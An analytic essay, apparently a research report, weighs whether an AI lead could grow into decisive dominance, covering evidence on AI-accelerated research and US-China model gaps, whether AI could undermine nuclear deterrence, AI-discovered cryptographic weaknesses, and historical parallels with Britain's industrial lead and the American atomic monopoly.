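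The sign of λ₁ depends on how much the leader's research speeds up as its AI improves, and on how quickly the follower learns from the results. Evidence that AI progress is accelerating bears only on the first. The follower's lag in months also matters less than how much AI improves during that time, which increases as progress speeds up.

The best evidence that AI now speeds up AI research comes from an eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.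 It saw no sign of major obstacles to progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

METR's result suggests the gap will widen as long as the gains stay inside the company, and Anthropic is trying to keep them there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

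But METR studied only one company, so its result cannot show whether that company is pulling away from its rivals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that other reasonable choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The difference between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers might mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

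Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score grew almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as it had before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies in both countries adopted the technique, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. The best score tracks only the leading models, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the countries widened or narrowed. The acceleration also probably owed more to a new training method than to AI doing research.

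Measures of the lag are more direct evidence about the gap, and some suggest it is closing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best private ones. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. Three months is a short lag by recent standards, but if progress is now twice as fast as in 2025, it represents as much improvement as six months did then.

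In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found stronger signs that open models were catching up with private ones. It put the lag at 4.4 months and calculated that the length of the tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for private models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, its data stopped on 1 September, and a rate measured over a few months may not last.

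By November, however, there was evidence that the American lead was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips across Asia and American companies had improved their defences against distillation. On one widely used index the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though part of that difference came from a recent change to the tests. If the nine-month estimate is right, the lead is growing in both months and capability.

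Some of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests to compare models over several years, because each test suits the models of its own period. When the best models can answer nearly every question on an old test, a much less capable model can score almost as well. A new test that is hard for all of them may show a large gap.

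All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when these models are included. If the best private model is three months ahead of the best public one, a rival three months behind the best public model is six months behind the best private one. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would reduce the gap.

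The measures give stronger evidence of faster progress than of a widening gap. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year. A steady lag at a faster pace would fit a positive λ₁. But estimates of the lag range from three to nine months, so it could have halved or doubled without anyone being sure.

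Sytsma advises governments to watch for the moment when an AI lead begins to compound, but even the company with the most data may be slow to notice it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A foreign government would have far less information than METR did.

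The evidence on deployment and income is just as mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That much use could help Chinese developers improve their models, which is the effect that β measures. Yet the owners of private models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. If that is still true, American companies have far more money to put into hardware, as the hardware moat requires. Rivals could weaken the moat without catching up, because a slightly worse but much cheaper model can force the leader to cut its prices.

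## Whether an AI lead can defeat nuclear deterrence

The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, ten times the gap that Sytsma's simulations treated as extreme, but they still cannot make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed such cases in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argue that even a very large AI lead will not bring complete dominance while rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

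The main comparison is between the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet if Washington threatens something Russia cares about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its government, Russia can respond with moves that raise the risk of nuclear war. Even if AI made the American economy 150 times the size of Russia's, Russian missiles could still reach American cities.

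Russia's protection comes from its second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares an intense conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

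Deterrence protects only what a country would risk its own destruction to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They expect that a nuclear power that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. The winner might prevail in one proxy war after another, which would give it a great deal of power but not the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

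To defeat nuclear deterrence, the holder of an AI lead would have to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list three ways to do this: destroy a rival's whole arsenal before it can be launched, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### Destroying the whole arsenal

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

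AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that human analysts would miss in data from thousands of sensors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large fleets of satellites. Some would use radar, which works day or night and in any weather, to look for the slight wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Others would send down pulses of light that can reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only when the sky is clear. The satellites would catch only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

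Submarines could still hide in the ocean. A submarine that stops moving leaves no wake, and the light pulses cannot reach one that is deep enough or under cloud. Today's underwater drones cannot operate for long or communicate secretly over long distances, so searching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some countermeasures are cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam the attacker's signals, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of foreign anti-submarine forces.

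However, navies do not always adapt in time. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

An attacker that is very likely to find and sink any one missile submarine could still fail to destroy a whole fleet. Suppose a rival has ten submarines and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. For a 99 per cent chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against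 each.

In practice, the attempts would probably not be independent. If one AI system analysed the data on all ten submarines, a trick that worked for one submarine might work for all of them. The table keeps the chance of sinking each submarine at 95 per cent and changes only how likely the failures are to occur together.

| How failures occur | At least one submarine survives | All ten survive | Average number of survivors |
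|---|---|---|---|
| Each submarine's escape is independent of the others | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| There is a 4% chance that the whole search fails, and other escapes are independent | 14% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Either all ten escape or none does | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

Shared failures make a perfect strike more likely but an imperfect one much worse. A strike that goes wrong usually leaves one submarine if failures are independent, but ten, carrying up to 2,000 warheads, if they are fully shared. The chance of a shared failure is also harder to estimate, because years of tracking submarines in peacetime might show an attacker its ordinary error rate but would not reveal a decoy that the rival was saving for a war.

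Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large lorries, which are hidden in tunnels and under bridges and moved in short bursts. AI looks more useful for finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training AI to recognise them.

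An attacker could target a mobile launcher without knowing its exact position by bombarding the whole area where it might be. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite detected it half an hour earlier, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut that delay to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 28 square kilometres, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads.

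The defender can enlarge the area again by simple means. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Crews can also hang netting over roads and build dummy launchers. Radar satellites would let the attacker see through darkness and cloud, but each convincing dummy would still add a target to destroy. In a war, the defender could shoot down some of the satellites.

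Missiles in underground silos cannot be hidden, but they can be launched quickly. A government that sees an attack coming could fire them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale suggests an attacker could shorten the warning by launching missiles from submarines on low paths, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The attacker would have to destroy the defender's silos, submarines and lorries at almost the same moment. If it had a 60 per cent chance of destroying every submarine and an independent 60 per cent chance of destroying every lorry, its chance of doing both would be only 36 per cent.

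Experts disagree about whether a first strike must destroy every enemy nuclear weapon to be useful. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more credible, even though a president who carried one out would still have to expect to lose some cities.

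### Cutting off the order to launch

An attacker could also try to stop a rival's leaders from ordering retaliation. In the United States, more than 150 systems warn of attacks, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders. They include satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but some bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit.

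Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. AI is already very good at hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

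Nuclear command networks are much harder targets than most companies' computers. Operators keep important parts off the internet and run backups that use different software and radio frequencies. An attacker could test its malware only on a copy of the network, built from whatever its spies had learned. It would probably also need access to the real network for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

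A successful cyberattack would probably give the attacker only a short time to destroy the weapons themselves. Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without new orders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

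Goldstein and Salib expect more such arrangements if governments come to fear AI. For instance, the United States might let more people order a launch if it thought AI-guided drones could assassinate the president. These measures would make retaliation more certain but also increase the danger of a launch by accident or by a rogue officer.

### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them all in less than half an hour. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

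AI could predict missiles' paths, help design lighter interceptors and distinguish warheads from decoys. To recognize decoys, it would need reliable data on how they appear to radar and heat sensors. Rivals have good reason to hide this data, and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it. Decoys also usually cost much less than interceptors.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this economic disadvantage. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford to outbuild the attacker. It could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to destroy any missiles that survived a first strike.

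But that example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, whereas Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, but decoys would still give the attacker the advantage.

Even a tenfold fall in cost looks ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of their spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Some of it might, since a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. The rival's costs would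 also have to stay high, but if its AI was only six months behind, its missiles would soon become cheaper too.

A perfect missile shield would not stop weapons that arrive in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Goldstein and Salib consider a state that hides a stockpile in a remote place and threatens to set it off if attacked, so it needs no way to deliver the weapons. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker as well.

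### Fearon's case that mutual vulnerability will last

Fearon concludes that neither AGI nor superintelligence will free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. He thinks debates about AI become useless if people can assume it has any power that physics allows, so he asks what even a superintelligence could not do. His examples are predicting which of two plans a general will choose by tossing a coin in a private room, and forecasting exactly how a process with an enormous number of interacting parts will turn out.

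A disarming strike would be such a process. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. More automation would remove some human errors but add machinery that might break. Fearon therefore doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, let alone guarantee it. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

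The cheap countermeasures strengthen Fearon's case. The defender can build decoys or cover a road with netting without AI as good as the attacker's, and only a few of its weapons need to survive for the attack to fail.

But Fearon's conclusion applies to states that have arranged their nuclear forces well. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines could leave it without a deterrent, while Russia would still have missiles on lorries and in silos. An AI lead could therefore defeat some nuclear powers' deterrents long before it defeated those of the strongest.

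A government could sabotage a rival's AI projects or put its own missiles on higher alert even because of fears that Fearon considers unfounded. Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

### When the attacker moves faster than the defender

The best reply to Fearon is that a rival might not have enough time to put countermeasures in place. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage grows faster, a rival may be vulnerable for a while, even though another year's work would have let it protect itself. An intelligence explosion or a slow bureaucracy in the rival's government would make such periods more likely.

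Goldstein and Salib report that Aschenbrenner expects the sensors and drones he envisions to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. They think he could be right but are unsure, partly because the weapons are old, simple and not connected to any network an AI could hack. They think the most common mistake about AI is underestimating how much it could change, and the second most common is assuming it could do anything.

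The drones would also take time to build, and rivals would probably notice the factories. The same applies to satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors. A sudden improvement in analysing intelligence would be much harder to see. If the United States already had the data that would reveal every Chinese launcher, and a new model learned to interpret it, nothing visible would change, and China might keep relying on hiding places that no longer worked.

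AI might also invent a new way of finding submarines. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI models have recently solved century-old problems in mathematics, so it would be rash to rule out surprises in physics. But a new sensor, unlike a proof, can't be checked by computer alone. Engineers would have to build it and test it at sea, which would give a rival more time to respond unless the discovery worked with existing equipment.

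Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need time to absorb even an overnight breakthrough. The holder of an AI lead could save time by letting AI systems plan and run a nuclear attack, but it would then be giving control to systems it had hardly tested.

### A secret lead in code-breaking

In December 2026 the public learned of a real AI lead that companies and officials had kept secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called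 the discovery new and valid, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the Trump administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

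For several months, a few American companies and officials knew about flaws that rivals may not have known about. This gave them a head start in replacing vulnerable systems, and it might also have helped American spies, because intelligence agencies store encrypted messages that they hope to read later. The flaws may also matter to armed forces, since the government's 2 December warning covered national security systems, which include military command and control and weapons equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

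The discovery did not give the United States a way to disarm anyone. Even a working attack on internet encryption would not stop a missile or prevent a British commander from opening the prime minister's letter. It might expose a submarine that sent a message, but not one that stayed silent. Fearon suggests protecting launch orders with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. A flaw in the mathematics behind internet encryption would not reveal those codes.

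The lead was also shared. Two companies found encryption weaknesses separately, and Google had made some progress toward finding them. Chinese developers a few months behind might therefore find them too. The public warning also gave every government a reason to replace its encryption.

Replacing encryption is slow, however. In 2026 the United States moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A country can know how to fix a weakness and still remain exposed for years. This supports Winter-Levy's warning about temporary vulnerability, although a nuclear power could repair its launch communications first.

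### Whether a leader would believe the AI

Some code-breaking discoveries are easy to check. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. The attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026).

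A president could not verify in advance that such a first strike would work. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Spies or ships could confirm some of the locations, but no search could prove that the system had found every weapon. Even if it had, the president could not test whether hundreds of missiles would hit their targets at the same moment.

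The president's own doubts could matter more than the system's estimate. Suppose the system estimates a 99 per cent chance that a strike would succeed, but the president sees a 10 per cent chance that the system has missed something basic, such as a hidden base. If it has, the president gives the strike a 50 per cent chance. The president's overall estimate of success is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94 per cent. Including these doubts raises the estimated risk of retaliation from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, and further estimates from the same system would do little to reduce it.

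The holder might prefer to threaten a strike rather than carry one out. Pimpale thinks a country able to disarm its rivals would have enormous bargaining power even if it never used the ability. But the rival would have to believe the threat, and convincing it could be difficult. If American negotiators showed Chinese officials a map of China's submarines, China would learn that they had been found and could move them, add decoys or prepare to launch on warning. If the negotiators showed nothing, China might assume they were bluffing. The threat would work best if China could not fix the weakness before the United States attacked, but then China might fire its missiles while it still had them.

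Moral and political objections could also restrain the holder. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders decided against a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate one. Pimpale argues that very accurate weapons could weaken such objections, because an attacker could use small warheads and perhaps kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But small warheads work only if the attacker knows almost exactly where each target is. If it had to bombard whole areas to hit the launchers, it would kill far more people.

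## What industrial and atomic leads gave Britain and the United States

Britain industrialised before any other country, and for four years after the Second World War only the United States had atomic bombs. Both leads looked overwhelming at the time, and writers on AI often compare the present with one of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. The two cases show how much power a large lead gave its holder, how long it lasted, what ended it, and what the holder came to rely on.

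### The size of Britain's lead

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, counting handmade as well as factory goods. The table gives some of his figures, in per cent. The figures for China and India are rough because few records survive.

| | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
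| United States | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in each of these years, but its lead per person was much larger. Bairoch estimated that in 1860 Britain made about three times as much per person as the United States and sixteen times as much as China. Britain was also strongest in the industries that others depended on. The historian Paul Kennedy calculated that around 1860 it had about 2 per cent of the world's people but produced roughly half of the world's coal and iron.

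Britain's share of world output rose from 1800 to a peak around 1880, but its relative lead over the United States shrank throughout that period. British output was more than five times American output in 1800, four times in 1830, less than three times in 1860 and about one and a half times in 1880. Over the same years, Britain went from making an eighth as much as China to making almost twice as much. Anyone looking only at Britain's share of the world total would have missed that the United States was catching up and would soon overtake it.

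### What the lead bought

Britain used its lead most directly against China. In 1839 Chinese officials seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants were smuggling, and Britain sent a fleet. Its most useful ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against the wind, bringing their guns within range of inland forts. In 1842 British troops took Zhenjiang and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. China then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. In a second war, from 1856 to 1860, Britain and France captured Beijing, and China opened more ports and legalised the opium trade.

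If Bairoch is right, China was still making more goods than Britain when the First Opium War began. Britain won because it had better ships and guns and could move them to places China had to defend. This supports one argument for AI dominance, that a country can defeat one with a larger economy if it has technology the other side cannot match or counter.

But Britain gained only an island and trading rights, not control of China, which the Qing dynasty ruled until 1912. Britain had setbacks even in these limited wars. In 1859, Chinese gunners at the Dagu forts sank or crippled several British gunboats and drove off the attack. In Afghanistan, where steamers were useless, Britain lost almost an entire force of about 4,500 soldiers in the retreat from Kabul in January 1842, a few months before it defeated China.

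Britain had even less power over other European states. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, hinted that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight other countries too. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year and took Schleswig and Holstein. Britain stayed out because it had a small army and no ally willing to fight. Its industry was then close to its peak relative to the rest of Europe, and it could have paid for a much larger army, but its voters and governments preferred low taxes. Britain's industrial lead was never decisive in Bostrom's sense, partly because Britain did not try to make it so.

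### Imported cotton and food

Industrial Britain relied on other countries for much of its food and textile fibre. In 1860 its mills got about 80 per cent of their raw cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Southern states held cotton back, expecting Britain to join the war on their side to get it. By the end of 1862 about half a million people in the cotton districts were living on poor relief or charity. Yet Britain stayed neutral. The mills had stocks, and merchants bought more cotton from India and Egypt at higher prices. The South knew how much cotton Britain used, but Britain's dependence also varied with its alternatives, which were better than the South had hoped.

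Food was harder to replace, and by 1913 Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat. In April 1917 German submarines were sinking ships so fast that Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the navy, told an American admiral that Britain could not continue the war if the losses went on. Warships then began to escort merchant ships in convoys, and the losses fell. By this time Britain depended for its food on the control of the sea that it had once used to open other countries' ports.

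The steam engines themselves posed no comparable threat because they had no aims of their own. Britain could depend on them heavily, as a modern city depends on electricity, without any risk that they would displace it. Britain's experience therefore provides a good deal of evidence about relying on suppliers but almost none about whether AI systems would obey.

Steam power did reinforce itself a little, because engines pumped water out of coal mines and the coal fuelled more engines. But people had to invent each better engine, and it took about thirty years to get from James Watt's improved design to the high-pressure engines that could drive a locomotive, so rivals had time to learn from each version before the next.

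### How the United States and Germany caught up

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Some methods still reached other countries. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs of its machines, sailed for the United States in 1789, and had built working copies in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. After the restrictions ended, British firms sold their machines abroad and British investors paid for a large part of the American railways. Each sale profited the seller, even if it helped a future rival of Britain.

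Other countries also made better use of some British inventions than Britain did. In 1856 William Perkin, a student in London, discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye, but by 1913 German companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. In the 1870s two Englishmen, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, found a way to make good steel from ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had huge deposits of such ore. By 1913 Britain produced less than half as much steel as Germany and about a quarter as much as the United States.

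Population explains much of the rest of Britain's relative decline. On the eve of the First World War, the United States had more than twice as many people as Britain, and Germany had almost 50 percent more. As their workers came to use similar machines, their total output was bound to overtake Britain's. By Bairoch's figures, Germany was still well behind Britain in output per person in 1913. A small country can hold a lead over larger ones only while its methods remain much better than theirs.

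### Ding's case for spreading over inventing

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that rising powers make their greatest gains from general-purpose technologies, which can improve work in almost every industry. These gains take decades to arrive, and most of them go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, whether or not it made the inventions. In a more common account, a country rises by dominating a new industry such as cotton, steel or chemicals, and collects large profits until others learn to copy it.

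Ding contrasts Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the best chemists and dominated the new chemical industry. The United States was behind in science, but its manufacturers spread the use of machine tools and interchangeable parts from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. They could do so because the country's schools trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and because firms agreed on standards, such as common screw sizes. Ding calls such schools and standards "skill infrastructure" and argues that they explain why the United States, not Germany, became the leading economy.

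The argument implies that a country gains more by teaching thousands of companies to use good AI models than by training the best one. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, cites Ding for the view that even a powerful AI might have little effect at first, because electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. This view challenges the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

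The main objection is that AI may remove the obstacle that slowed earlier technologies. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and learn by trial and error what the new motors could do. If AI systems could do the work of engineers, they could supply the skills that Ding considers scarce. A country would then need fewer engineering colleges and more chips, and the country with the best models might also spread them fastest. The institutional delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe would remain, so the objection is strong for software and weaker for hospitals, power stations and armies.

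Ding's theory is also about economic growth over decades, but a weapon can change the balance of power much sooner. The atomic bomb did so in 1945, before nuclear technology had contributed anything to the American economy.

### How many bombs the United States had

The United States had an atomic monopoly from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Harry Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage but did not foresee how strongly Joseph Stalin would react. Stalin took the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union.

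For most of the four years of its monopoly, the United States had very few nuclear weapons. The government kept the early numbers secret until 1993, when the energy secretary released them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The Department of Energy figures are lower than those Gartner gives in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of historical statistics.

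| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Even the lower figures overstate how many bombs the United States could have used in the early years. When the Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947, the country probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry atomic weapons. By the Department of Energy's count, the stockpile grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly, so when the monopoly ended, the United States was still approaching the strength that people imagined it already had.

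### What the monopoly bought

The bomb's clearest success was against Japan, which surrendered in August 1945 after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still argue about which mattered more. The bomb achieved little against the Soviet Union. Soviet troops left northern Iran in the spring of 1946, and Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The American monopoly on the bomb did not prevent Communist parties from taking power across Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in 1948, or from winning the civil war in China in 1949.

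The United States also tried to turn its lead into a permanent settlement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no veto for the great powers. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. At the end of the year ten of the twelve members of the United Nations commission supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

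Baruch's offer resembles the one Aschenbrenner would make to China. Both ask the rival to accept limits and trust the leader, and both promise it a share of the peaceful benefits. Stalin had reasons to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States kept its bombs, and if the agreement then collapsed, only the Americans would know how to build more. Stalin also expected to have his own bomb before long, which made the offer less attractive to him than it would have been to a rival with no hope of catching up.

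In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. Newspapers took them for atomic bombers, although none was equipped to carry an atomic bomb. American and British aircraft kept West Berlin supplied with food and coal for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly on atomic bombs had not stopped Stalin from starting the crisis, though it may have been one reason why Soviet fighters did not shoot at the transport planes.

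Meanwhile the United States had come to rely on the bomb. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in Europe. American plans for a war in Europe therefore began with an atomic attack from the air. The bombers would have needed airfields in Britain and other countries, since most of them could not reach Soviet cities from the United States and return. The United States also depended on a mine in the Belgian Congo for most of the uranium in its bombs. When the monopoly ended, Truman approved more bombs before rebuilding the army, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

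### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to make sure it lasted. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country that was not a firm ally build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it had got far. This is the fourth step in the argument for AI dominance, in which the holder of the lead stops its rivals' programmes by force. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also argued in these years for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

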